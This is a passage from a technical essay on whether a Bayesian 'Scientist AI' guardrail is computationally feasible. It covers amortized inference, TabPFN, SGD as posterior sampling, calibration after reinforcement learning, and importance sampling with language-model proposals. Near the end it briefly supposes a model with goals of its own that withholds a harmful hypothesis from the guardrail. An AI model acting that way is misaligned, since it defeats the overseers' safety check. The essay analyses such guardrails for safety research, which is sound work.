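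We can illustrate what the network learns with theories A and B from the first section. In 100,000 simulated worlds, A is true in 80,000 and B in 20,000. The observed data have probability 0.01 under A and 0.04 under B, so they appear in 800 worlds of each type. Among these 1,600 worlds, the action does harm in none of the A worlds and in 60% of the B worlds, which is 480 worlds, or 30% of the total. This 30% is the posterior predictive probability of harm, and the simulation produced it by counting, without multiplying a prior by a likelihood or dividing by a sum over theories.

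The general result takes one line of algebra. Fix the data and the question, and let p(y) be the true posterior predictive probability of answer y and q(y) the network's. The network's average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the KL divergence from p to q, which is zero only when they are equal. The average loss over all simulated data and questions has the same form, so a network that reaches the lowest possible loss gives the exact Bayesian answer to every question the simulator can produce. In the example, the average loss is 0.611 nats for answering 0.3 and 0.765 nats for answering 0.1. The difference of 0.154 nats is the KL divergence.

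The loss is averaged under the true posterior predictive, so it heavily penalises ignoring a possibility. A network that missed theory B and gave harm a probability of 0 would incur an infinite loss in each of the 480 worlds where harm occurs. Defenders of the amortized design can fairly say that ordinary training, given the right examples, penalises the failure that worries them most. But the penalty is weaker for rare data. These data appear in only 1.6% of simulated worlds, so answering 0.1 raises the overall loss by only about 0.0025 nats. If a network has limited capacity, training might leave such an error in place to reduce the loss elsewhere.

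Training on a simulated world takes one forward and one backward pass, just as training on an ordinary example does. When a fast simulator is available, amortized Bayesian prediction therefore takes about the same compute per example as ordinary training.

### Small tables of data

Samuel Müller, Noah Hollmann and colleagues (2022) built a method on this result in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. Their *prior-data fitted networks* take a whole dataset and a new case as input, and predict the answer for that case in a single pass. The researchers first tried them on Gaussian processes, a family of models whose exact posterior a computer can calculate, and the networks matched it almost perfectly. On problems with no exact solution, the networks were more than 200 times faster than existing approximations in several set-ups.

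The most successful application is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as medical records or customer lists. In *TabPFN* (2023), Hollmann and colleagues wrote a simulator that draws random causal graphs, favoring simple ones, and generates a table from each. They trained one network on about 9 million of these tables, which took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The network handled tables with up to 1,000 rows, 100 numerical columns and 10 classes. On 18 real datasets of this size, it beat boosted decision trees, the usual choice for such data. It did about as well as automated systems that search through many models, and was up to 230 times faster, or up to 5,700 times faster with a graphics processor.

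Later versions of TabPFN handle larger tables. Hollmann and colleagues trained the second version for two weeks on eight graphics processors, using about 130 million synthetic tables. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025) reported that it outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released by Prior Labs in November 2025, takes up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and its developers reported that it matched a complex combination of models tuned for four hours. *TabICLv2* (2026), by Jingang Qu, David Holzmüller and colleagues, described a rival trained on synthetic tables that outperformed a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 without any tuning of its own and could handle about a million rows.

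These networks are good evidence that Bayesian prediction does not always take too much compute to be competitive. They approximate a posterior over a large space of causal models, run on the same chips as other networks, and beat methods that practitioners had refined for years. Their results on real tables also show that a network can be useful even when no one thinks the simulator describes the world accurately.

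### A simulator for the whole world

TabPFN's developers chose its prior, so their simulator can produce unlimited correct examples from it. A Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, and in principle a program could draw theories from it and simulate their consequences. But a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior probability of about 1 in 2^1000, so no program would ever draw it. Nearly all the simulated worlds would follow very short theories and look nothing like ours. A network trained on them would have to extrapolate to the real world, and the guarantee from the loss covers only worlds that the simulator produces often.

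The real dataset is also too large for the Predictor to read in full for every prediction, as TabPFN does with its table. It would contain trillions of words, which do not fit in the input of any current network, so training has to store their content in the weights. The Predictor must learn the posterior for this one dataset, rather than learn to be right on average over millions of datasets as TabPFN does.

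Work on tables gives a small example of what happens when the prior is wrong. In *Real-TabPFN*, Anurag Garg and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN further on real tables and found that its accuracy improved substantially on 29 benchmark datasets. If the synthetic tables had captured everything that matters about real ones, the extra training would have helped little. Developers can correct the prior for tables and check each new simulator against real benchmarks because real tables come with answers, but they can't do either for latent statements, which don't.

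The 2025 design would instead learn its simulator, the world model, from real data. This requires an approximate posterior over theories before any simulation can start. GFlowNets can in principle provide one, but the likelihood in their score covers the whole dataset. If scoring a theory means running a network forward over every record, and a forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a training step, then scoring one theory takes about a third as much compute as an ordinary pretraining run, which reads most of its text once. Scoring 1,000 theories would take as much compute as about 330 training runs.

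A defender can reply that most theories concern only a few records. A hypothesis about the side effects of one drug does not change the probability of anything written about bridges, so the system can skip those records when it compares two theories of the drug. If one record in a million is relevant to each theory, scoring 1,000 such theories takes about 0.03% of the compute of a training run. This works only if the system knows which records are relevant, and it does not help with theories that affect a large share of the data, such as one about how reliable newspapers are.

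Another option is to score each theory on a random sample of the records and scale up the result. This estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose there are a million records and the difference between two theories' log-probabilities varies by about 0.1 nats from record to record. A sample of 1,000 records estimates the total difference with a typical error of about 3,000 nats, but a difference of only 5 nats makes one theory about 150 times as probable as the other. Training can average out the noise over many steps, but reducing the error to 1 nat for this one comparison would take 10 billion evaluations, 10,000 times as many as scoring every record once. A network that shares what it learns between similar theories would need fewer, though how many fewer is an open question.

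The 2026 design does not put a whole theory of the world through this process at each step. The Predictor trains on records one after another, and the Explainer proposes a few latent statements that would help explain each record. This is much closer to ordinary training. However, Bengio and colleagues define the training objective by its minimum, the posterior, rather than by a formula that a developer could use to estimate the compute required. They list approximating the posterior efficiently, with calibrated uncertainty, among the open problems.

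### Teaching a language model to sample explanations

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024), by Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, provides some direct evidence on latent explanations from an experiment with existing language models. It treats the reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden variable. A language model can assign a probability to a text made up of the question, a piece of reasoning and the answer, in that order. The posterior probability of that reasoning, given the question and the answer, is proportional to this probability.

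Computing exact probabilities by adding up the scores is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible pieces of reasoning that are 20 tokens long. Ordinary sampling from the model doesn't help, because it produces reasoning that is likely given the question alone, without the answer. Hu and colleagues used a GFlowNet objective to fine-tune the model to produce each piece of reasoning roughly in proportion to its score. The objective needs scores only for the reasoning that the model samples, and computing each score takes one pass over a short text.

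They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. One task was to classify sentences about films as opinion or fact. With 10 labelled examples, the model trained with the method was right 71.4% of the time, against 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. With 20 examples, the scores were 81.1% and 69.1%. With 50, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%, as one would expect if modelling the reasoning mainly makes up for a shortage of data.

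The second task was to add and subtract several small numbers with the help of a simple calculator. The new method solved 95.2% of problems with three numbers and 75.4% of those with four. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 72.1% and 19.6%, and a standard reinforcement learning method did worse than both. The new method solved 40.7% of problems with five numbers, which were longer than any in training, compared with 12.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

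These are large gains on small tasks, and they show that a network can learn to sample from an intractable posterior over text without running a random walk for each question. But the posterior is GPT-J's own. It gives the probability of each line of reasoning given the answer, with GPT-J's probabilities serving as both the prior and the likelihood. Each piece of reasoning also had to explain only one answer, so the researchers avoided the computation needed to score a theory against a whole dataset. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that nobody had shown that such methods work at the scale of frontier models.

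### What the explanations cost

The Explainer is the part of the 2026 design that could make training much more expensive. The calculation includes its latent statements during training as well as when a user asks a question. Most of the training data are records that somebody made a claim, and whenever the system learns from one, the explanation has to include whether the claim is true.

Suppose a statement is 50 tokens long and the system scores it under 4 sampled explanations of 200 tokens each. The Predictor processes the statement 4 times, each time after a different explanation, for a total of 4 × 250 = 1,000 tokens. An ordinary language model processes the 50 tokens once, so the Predictor processes 20 times as many. If a separate Explainer of the same size has to generate the explanations first, their 800 tokens also go through a second network, and the multiple rises to 36. Meta used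 15 trillion tokens to pretrain the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At 20 times as many, the Predictor would process 300 trillion.

The multiple depends on choices that developers control. If the same four explanations serve a whole document of 1,000 tokens, the Predictor reads 4,800 tokens instead of 1,000, or 4.8 times as many. If the system uses explanations for only a tenth of its statements and reads the rest directly, it needs 2.9 times the ordinary compute on average. But explanations for a whole document will be less specific, and the Predictor gets no practice in explaining the statements that it reads directly.

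Processing the data adds a smaller amount of compute. A program has to go through the raw text and mark each claim with its source, date and type. Wiblin suggested using language models for this, and Bengio said that was the plan. If the labelling model needs a tenth as much compute per token as the Predictor and runs only forward passes, one pass over the text takes about 3% of the compute of an ordinary training run. Writing the labels out would take more compute, but other training runs could reuse the processed data.

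Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, already use many times more computation at run time than models that answer directly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in May 2025 that an update to its R1 model used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on a mathematics competition, up from 12,000 for the previous version, and that accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. Using 1,000 tokens to judge whether an action is dangerous is modest by comparison. Customers have also been willing to pay for better answers, so a Predictor that used explanations only for hard or risky questions could fit the industry's existing economics.

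Reasoning models are weaker evidence about the cost of training, because they mostly learn to write chains of thought after pretraining on ordinary text, using selected problems whose answers a program can check. The Scientist AI would need explanations for much of the corpus during the equivalent of pretraining. Two experiments suggest that such explanations can be useful. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Eric Zelikman and colleagues continued pretraining a model with 7 billion weights while it generated a short rationale after each token of web text. Without any training on the test tasks, its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues added inferred background reasoning to mathematical text before training a model on it. The model scored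 25.4% on a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the same amount of the original text.

In both experiments, the models being compared had seen similar amounts of original text, and those with added reasoning processed many more tokens. The results therefore show that latent reasoning gets more out of the data, but not that it uses compute better than a larger network or more text would. It may be worthwhile for developers who are running short of good text but still adding chips. In that case, Bengio's argument that computation alone limits his method would count in its favour, because the method would turn compute into accuracy after new data had run out.

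The compute needed depends on how accurate the Predictor has to be. With four sampled explanations, the harm estimate in the example of theories A and B has a typical error of 0.15 around the true 0.3, and one time in 16 none of the four samples includes B. Reducing the typical error to 0.03 takes 100 samples, or 25,000 tokens for a 50-token statement, which is 500 times as many as ordinary training uses. If the Explainer names theory B itself, two passes, one with B true and one with B false, give the average with no sampling error, but with 10 such statements there are 1,024 combinations.

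More samples also don't reduce errors in the Predictor's own probabilities, including the amortization gap, the error that arises because one network has to serve every query. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring these errors to future work. Until someone does, nobody can say how many explanations a Predictor needs to be safe enough, and the factor of 20 could be too high or far too low. LawZero plans to train small models both ways on the same data and compare them, which could begin to replace the factor of 20 with a measured figure.

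## The case that ordinary networks already approximate Bayesian prediction

The amortized design needs a new training objective, but some researchers think the existing objective already brings a network close to the Bayesian answer. The evidence comes from how networks learn from training data and how language models learn from prompts.

### Training as sampling from a posterior

Suppose someone sets a network's weights at random, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise tries again. The networks kept this way are exact samples from a Bayesian posterior. The prior of a function is the chance that random weights produce it, and its likelihood is 1 if it fits all the data and 0 otherwise. Nobody trains large networks this way, because almost no random network fits. But if gradient descent arrived at each function about as often as this procedure does, every trained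 network would be approximately a posterior sample, without extra computation. Greenblatt's claim that an ensemble is a small sample from the posterior depends on something like this being true.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary training approximates sampling from the Bayesian posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and repeated the training a million times from different starting weights. They counted two trained networks as the same if they gave the same labels to 100 new images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. They then drew a million samples from the posterior, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

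For the labellings that came up often, the two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings carried 90% of the probability under both methods. The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior samples. The researchers found similar agreement for other network designs, photographs of clothing and film reviews. They concluded that the preference for functions that generalise is mostly present before training starts.

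A factor of ten is a small error on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it can matter a lot to a guardrail. If a theory that predicts harm has a posterior probability of 5% and gradient descent finds it 0.5% of the time, an ensemble of 100 trained networks will miss it 61% of the time, compared with 0.6% for 100 samples from the posterior. A million training runs also can't measure the probability of functions much rarer than one in a million, and Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that the agreement extends to unlikely functions. Their test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment provides little evidence about unusual inputs, where Skalse thought Bayesian methods would help most.

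*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that infinite-width results do not directly apply to practical networks. Experiments on finite networks have reached different conclusions. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein drew random weights until the network made no training errors. Greater width improved the networks trained by gradient descent but left the random ones mostly unaffected, which suggests that gradient descent adds a bias of its own. Another group, using methods from molecular simulation, found that random solutions often generalised as well as trained ones.

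Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and the other group far more, so Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new images. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training sets grew. This trend favours the view that ordinary training is nearly Bayesian, but the networks had at most about 150,000 weights, each limited to two values.

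In theory, gradient descent and Bayesian learning can differ a lot. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a simple model, random solutions generalise badly when the model is wide relative to its depth, so gradient descent is necessary. Supporters of the Bayesian view sometimes cite singular learning theory, which relates how well a model generalises to the geometry of its good solutions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly describe gradient descent.

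Greenblatt also argued that a single large network already behaves much like an ensemble, so samples from the posterior would differ little. This has some support in image recognition, where Andreas Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that removing one layer from a very deep network hardly changed its accuracy. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, an error rate below 2% means that two trained networks disagreed on fewer than four of the 100 images on average. But the chance of a mistake varied a lot from image to image, so the disagreements fell mainly on a few hard cases, where a guardrail matters most.

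Even a perfect sampler would not be enough on its own, because a network that represents only theory A or only theory B cannot output 0.3. A single network has to represent both theories at once to do that. The evidence that some networks do comes from their behaviour on prompts.

### Updating on the prompt

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it is a form of Bayesian inference. They modelled the training text as a collection of documents, each written under a hidden concept such as a topic and a format. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far:

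P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, concept) × P(concept | text)

The second factor is a posterior over concepts, and each example in a prompt is evidence that sharpens it. This is the previous section's result about simulated worlds, with documents in place of worlds. Xie and colleagues proved it for an ideal predictor and a simple kind of synthetic text, and found that small networks trained on such text behaved as expected. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result does not show that a model treats an arbitrary prompt in ordinary language this way, or that gradient descent on the weights is a Bayesian procedure.

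Later work compares the predictions of small networks with exact Bayesian answers. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) surveys this work and reports that capable transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, closely follow the Bayesian predictor on the families of tasks they trained on but depart from it on other tasks.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) went further and recovered the posterior itself in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They trained a small transformer on sequences of zeros and ones, each from a source with its own hidden frequency of ones. They gave it 32 symbols, 5 of them ones, had it continue the sequence many times, and calculated the frequency of ones in each completed sequence. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for the source's frequency with a mean of 0.18 and 90% of its weight between about 0.08 and 0.29. The distribution of the calculated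 frequencies closely matched this posterior.

The same experiments show that the network's prior depends on details of training. When Aswadi and colleagues trained it on only a few tasks, the network behaved as if those were the only possible ones. With many tasks, it behaved as if any task of that type could occur, although considering only the training tasks would have predicted the training data better. With 32 regression tasks, it began with the broad prior and moved towards the narrower one during training. A frontier model's prior would likewise come from its data and training schedule, whereas Bengio wants to choose one that favours short theories.

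When Aswadi and colleagues gave the regression network prompts unlike its training data, the posterior they recovered matched neither the broad prior nor the list. They don't know whether the network departed from Bayes' rule or their method failed, because the conditions that make the method valid are hard to check. They also don't know whether the method would work on a large language model.

### The martingale test

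Large language models have faced a harder test. When the order of some observations carries no information, as with flips of one coin, a Bayesian predictor must have the *martingale property*, which means that reading data it generated itself does not change its prediction on average. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the first flip is heads. The probability of heads on a later flip is then 2/3. If the predictor generates a second flip, it generates heads with probability 2/3, which raises its prediction to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before.

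Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 flips of a simulated coin, let it continue the sequence, and compared the continuations with those of an exact Bayesian model. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them fell outside it. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian model in other settings. On an invented medical task written in words, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, failed.

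Falck and colleagues also measured how fast each model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more flips. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The test is strict, as they acknowledge. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step will have lost track by the hundredth step 63% of the time, even though each prediction was nearly right. For this reason, they kept most continuations short. The models are also at least two generations old, so the results do not show how current ones would do.

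Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the company Hassana Labs, accept in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that language models are not exactly Bayesian, and measure how far they fall short. They gave two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 sequences of 256 symbols and compared each model's predictions of the next symbol with the exact Bayesian answer. With two possible symbols, the model with 7 billion weights lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to that answer, and the one with 14 billion lost 0.011 bits. Before measuring this, they mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions to guard against very large losses. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequency, especially when there were few examples.

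This is a good answer for predicting the next symbol, but a less good one for knowing how uncertain the model should be. The smaller model's probabilities were off by about 0.04 on average. After 256 flips, the posterior over a coin's bias has a standard deviation of at most about 0.03, so the model's error is as large as the uncertainty it would have to report. Methods that divide a language model's uncertainty into ignorance and chance have to assume that the model behaves like a Bayesian. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes that assumption more plausible by shuffling the examples in the prompt and averaging the results, which takes extra computation for every query.

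### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

In the coin experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that this may be due to instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tests of calibration fit this explanation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a broad set of exam questions and that later training made it much less so. Anthropic researchers led by Saurav Kadavath had found a milder problem in 2022. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had made their model's probabilities too extreme, but flattening them all with a single adjustment largely corrected this.

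The cause is probably the reward. Unlike the log loss used in pretraining, much reinforcement learning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that such rewards tend to harm calibration. Adding a term that scores the model's stated confidence against the outcome improved calibration substantially with no loss of accuracy.

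So the claim that ordinary training is enough holds best for pretrained models, but the models companies sell have since had a lot of reinforcement learning. The remedy is simple, but it requires changing the training objective. It also restores only calibration, and a perfectly calibrated model can still be unable to identify gaps in its knowledge.

### Two coins with the same probability

If one coin is known to be fair and another has a bias equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.5 for both, and a calibrated predictor gives the same answer for each. The uncertainty about the fair coin's next flip is all due to chance, but much of the uncertainty about the other coin's is epistemic, and a few flips would reduce it.

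Two flips tell the coins apart. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For the other, we average the square of the bias over all its possible values, which gives 1/3. The general rule is that

P(two heads) − P(heads)² = the variance of the bias

The difference here is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, a standard deviation of 0.29. For the fair coin it is zero.

A developer might hope to get this information by having the network output a distribution over the bias instead of one probability. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman showed in 2022 why training on single outcomes does not achieve this. Suppose each training example is one flip of a new coin of the second type. If the loss depends on the average of the reported distribution, a network that reports a bias of exactly 0.5 with certainty and one that reports a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 both have an average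 loss of 0.693 nats, so training cannot distinguish them. If the log loss is instead calculated for each possible bias and averaged over the reported distribution, the correct uniform report has an average loss of 1 nat and the false certainty still has 0.693, so training favours the false certainty. In 2023 they generalised the argument and found no loss function that rewards accurate reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way that the log loss rewards accurate probabilities.

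Daniel Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a network should learn from pairs of independent answers to the same question instead of single answers, and see the first answer while it predicts the second. If a coin is known to be fair, seeing the first flip leaves the predicted chance of heads at 0.5. If the coin's bias is unknown and all biases are equally likely, a first head raises the prediction to 2/3. The size of the change measures what the network didn't know.

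Johnson and colleagues proved that a network which uses the first answer exactly as much as it helps has a stronger kind of calibration: among questions that it treats alike, the variance it computes matches the real variance of the true probabilities. This variance covers ignorance due to too small a network as well as too little data, and it supports confidence intervals with a guarantee. The intervals can be wide. For the source that produced 5 ones in 32 symbols, a general inequality based on the mean and variance guarantees only that at least 90% of the posterior lies between 0 and 0.38, while the exact 90% range is 0.08 to 0.29.

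From 2021, Ian Osband and colleagues at DeepMind developed a related idea, *epistemic neural networks*, which take an extra random input. Such a network would output 0.5 for the fair coin whatever the extra input is, but its output for the unknown coin would vary from 0 to 1. Holding the extra input fixed over several flips and then averaging over its values gives a *joint prediction*, a probability for the whole set of outcomes. Osband's team reported that a small network of this kind, attached to a conventional one, gave better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of networks, with far less computation. Its output varies on unfamiliar inputs largely because the designers build in a fixed random component, which acts as a prior. Training does not create this variation from single outcomes, so the method is consistent with the result of Bengs and colleagues.

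Language models partly avoid the problem because they read sequences. If a document records many flips of one coin, the model has to predict the second after seeing the first, so ordinary training rewards the right joint probability. This is why Aswadi and colleagues could recover a posterior from a network with no special output for uncertainty. Falck and colleagues similarly argue that whole continuations, unlike a single prediction, can identify epistemic uncertainty if the model has the martingale property. But much of what a guardrail has to judge appears in the record only once, so there is no second observation to predict.

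### What a confidence interval from the Predictor would mean

The Predictor takes a context with each question, so it can answer the two-coin question without a special output. In the example of theories A and B, the probability of harm is 0.3. If the context included an identical earlier trial in which the same action did harm, theory A would be ruled out and the probability would rise to 0.6. If the 0.3 were pure chance under a single known theory, it would stay at 0.3. If a Predictor matched the posterior both with and without the earlier trial in its context, comparing its two answers would show which kind of uncertainty it had. The training objective therefore has to cover questions about repeated trials, including trials that never took place. Real records don't contain answers for those, so the answers would have to come from simulated cases or from consistency with the Predictor's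 other answers.

The confidence intervals that Bengio and colleagues propose in the 2026 paper measure computational uncertainty, not disagreement between theories. The Predictor would judge statements such as "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.26 and 0.34". The posterior is a fixed number once the prior and the data are fixed, so the statement is either true or false, and any doubt about it comes from limited computation. In the example the statement is true, although one theory puts the risk at 0 and the other at 0.6. A user who took the narrow interval to mean that the risk is well understood would be mistaken.

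Such an interval would still help to set safety margins, but Bengio and colleagues derive it from an error bound that they assume. Training the Predictor to estimate the bound runs into a version of the problem with single outcomes, because the data contain no posterior values. Those values would have to come from problems small enough to solve exactly, and the Predictor would then have to generalise to problems that nobody can solve exactly.

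An experiment could settle whether ordinary training is enough. Researchers would generate many small worlds with known priors and train two networks of the same size on them with equal compute, one using ordinary next-word prediction and the other using the Predictor's objective. A third network could start as a pretrained language model and continue training with the Predictor's objective, a comparison that Bengio and colleagues suggest. LawZero's planned comparison of small models could take this form.

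The researchers should score the networks by log loss on groups of outcomes, because single outcomes cannot distinguish the networks. A network that treats the unknown coin as fair loses nothing on one flip, 0.057 nats on two, and about 1.08 on ten. The researchers would also count how often the networks' 90% intervals contain the exact posterior probability, and how often intervals for a coin's bias contain the true bias. They would need to repeat these tests on types of problem absent from training, and again after reinforcement learning. If the ordinary network kept up throughout, the new objective would add little. On present evidence, it would probably keep up on familiar problems and fall behind on unfamiliar ones.

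## The case for language models that propose and Bayes' rule that weighs

A language model that is only roughly Bayesian may still be good at thinking of explanations. Advocates of a hybrid would have the model suggest hypotheses and a program calculate each one's weight from its prior, its likelihood and how readily the model suggests it. Unlike a Scientist AI, such a system can start from an existing model.

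### Ten draws from three hypotheses

Statisticians call the weighing step *importance sampling*. Suppose a language model proposes three hypotheses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their prior times likelihood is 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. These products sum to 0.06, so the posterior probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. In a real problem the sum is out of reach, so the program draws hypotheses from the model and gives each draw a weight:

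weight = (prior × likelihood) / (probability that the model proposes the hypothesis)

If ten draws happen to fall in the ratio 7:2:1, the calculation goes like this:

| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Proposal probability | Weight per draw | Draws | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.029 | 7 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/6 |

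The shares match the posterior, although the program never used the sum. The average weight, 0.6/10 = 0.06, also gives an estimate of the sum. If only hypothesis 2 predicts harm, with probability 0.6, a guardrail that used the model's raw proposals would estimate the risk at 0.12. The weights raise the estimate to the correct 0.3.

The correction makes the ten draws less informative, because a few heavily weighted ones now determine most of the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 0.36/0.0607, or about 5.9, so the ten weighted draws are about as informative as six draws from the posterior. Real draws will also rarely split exactly 7:2:1. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten is hypothesis 2, in which case the program gives it no weight.

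### How many draws it takes

The further the proposals are from the posterior, the more draws are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number is roughly e raised to the KL divergence between the proposal distribution and the posterior, averaged under the posterior. The estimate is probably close with far more draws than this and probably wrong with far fewer. In the example, the divergence is 0.30 nats and e to the power 0.30 is about 1.3, so a few draws are enough.

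But the divergence adds up over the parts of a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis consists of 100 separate yes/no statements, each true with posterior probability 0.7, and the model guesses each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.082 nats per statement and 8.2 nats in total, which requires about 3,700 draws. With 1,000 statements, it is 82 nats and requires about 5 × 10^35 draws. A model that is slightly wrong at every step therefore can't usefully propose long theories unless something corrects it along the way.

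The theorem also requires the logarithm of the weight to stay near its average over most of the posterior. A missed explanation breaks that condition, as an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows. Suppose the model proposes a million hypotheses equally often, and one of them holds half the posterior while the others share the rest. The formula gives about 500 draws. After 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance that the important hypothesis has not come up. In that case every weight is equal, the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible, and the estimate gives zero to a hypothesis with a probability of one half. Accurate estimates take well over a million draws.

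*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates accuracy to a different quantity, the ratio of posterior to proposal probability, averaged under the posterior. It is 1.69 for the three hypotheses (10/1.69 gives the 5.9) and about 250,000 for the million. The large value reveals the danger, but calculating it requires knowing about the hypothesis that the model failed to propose. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove something similar about the common rule of stopping once the estimated variance is small. For any chosen tolerance, there is a number of draws by which sampling will very probably have stopped, however hard the problem is.

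Developers can still improve the odds of finding a harmful hypothesis by asking the model how an action could go wrong. Suppose the hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.02, and the model proposes it one time in 1,000 when asked neutrally but 30% of the time when asked what could go wrong. Ten neutral draws will miss it 99% of the time, while ten more draws with the second prompt will find it 97% of the time. The second prompt does not inflate the estimated risk, because the weight divides by the average of the two proposal probabilities. This works only for harms that the model can propose when prompted. If the model had goals of its own and left a hypothesis out, the weights could not recover it.

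### Extending, weighing and resampling

*Sequential Monte Carlo* weights hypotheses while the language model is still writing them. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this with a model that must continue "The Fed says" using only words of at most five letters. A common solution is to block any piece of text that would immediately break the rule. With this method, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck, because the method doesn't check ahead of time whether a word can be finished within the limit.

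Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with "the" 90% of the time and with "it" 10% of the time. After "the", only 1% of the probability for the next word goes to words that obey the rule, and after "it", 80% does. Bayes' rule compares 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "it" should start 90% of the valid continuations. Blocking alone still starts with "the" 90% of the time. Sequential Monte Carlo runs, say, ten continuations in parallel, called *particles*, and repeats three steps:

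1. *Extend.* Each particle gets its next word from the allowed words. About nine particles began with "the" and one with "it".
2. *Weigh.* The program multiplies each particle's weight by the share of probability that the allowed words had, which is 0.01 for the nine and 0.8 for the one.
3. *Resample.* The program draws ten new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal. The particle that began with "it" holds 0.8 of a total weight of 0.89, so about nine of the new particles are copies of it.

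The copies then continue separately. Plain importance sampling would have finished all ten texts before showing that nine were nearly worthless. But because copies share a beginning, repeated resampling can leave every particle descended from the same early guess. Programs therefore often resample only when the effective sample size drops below a threshold, such as a third of the number of particles. In the example it is 1.2 out of 10, which is below that threshold. Lew and colleagues extend several copies of each particle and then thin them out without keeping duplicates. They also store the network's intermediate results, so that shared text passes through it only once, and say the total compute is about the same as for beam search, a standard way of keeping several candidate texts at once.

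Their experiment shows how much the proposals matter. The task was to write a sentence that is probable under two different prompts. Proposals based on both prompts approximated the same posterior better than proposals based on one prompt, with the other used only for weighing. The paper is a short workshop piece without benchmark scores.

### Tests on real tasks

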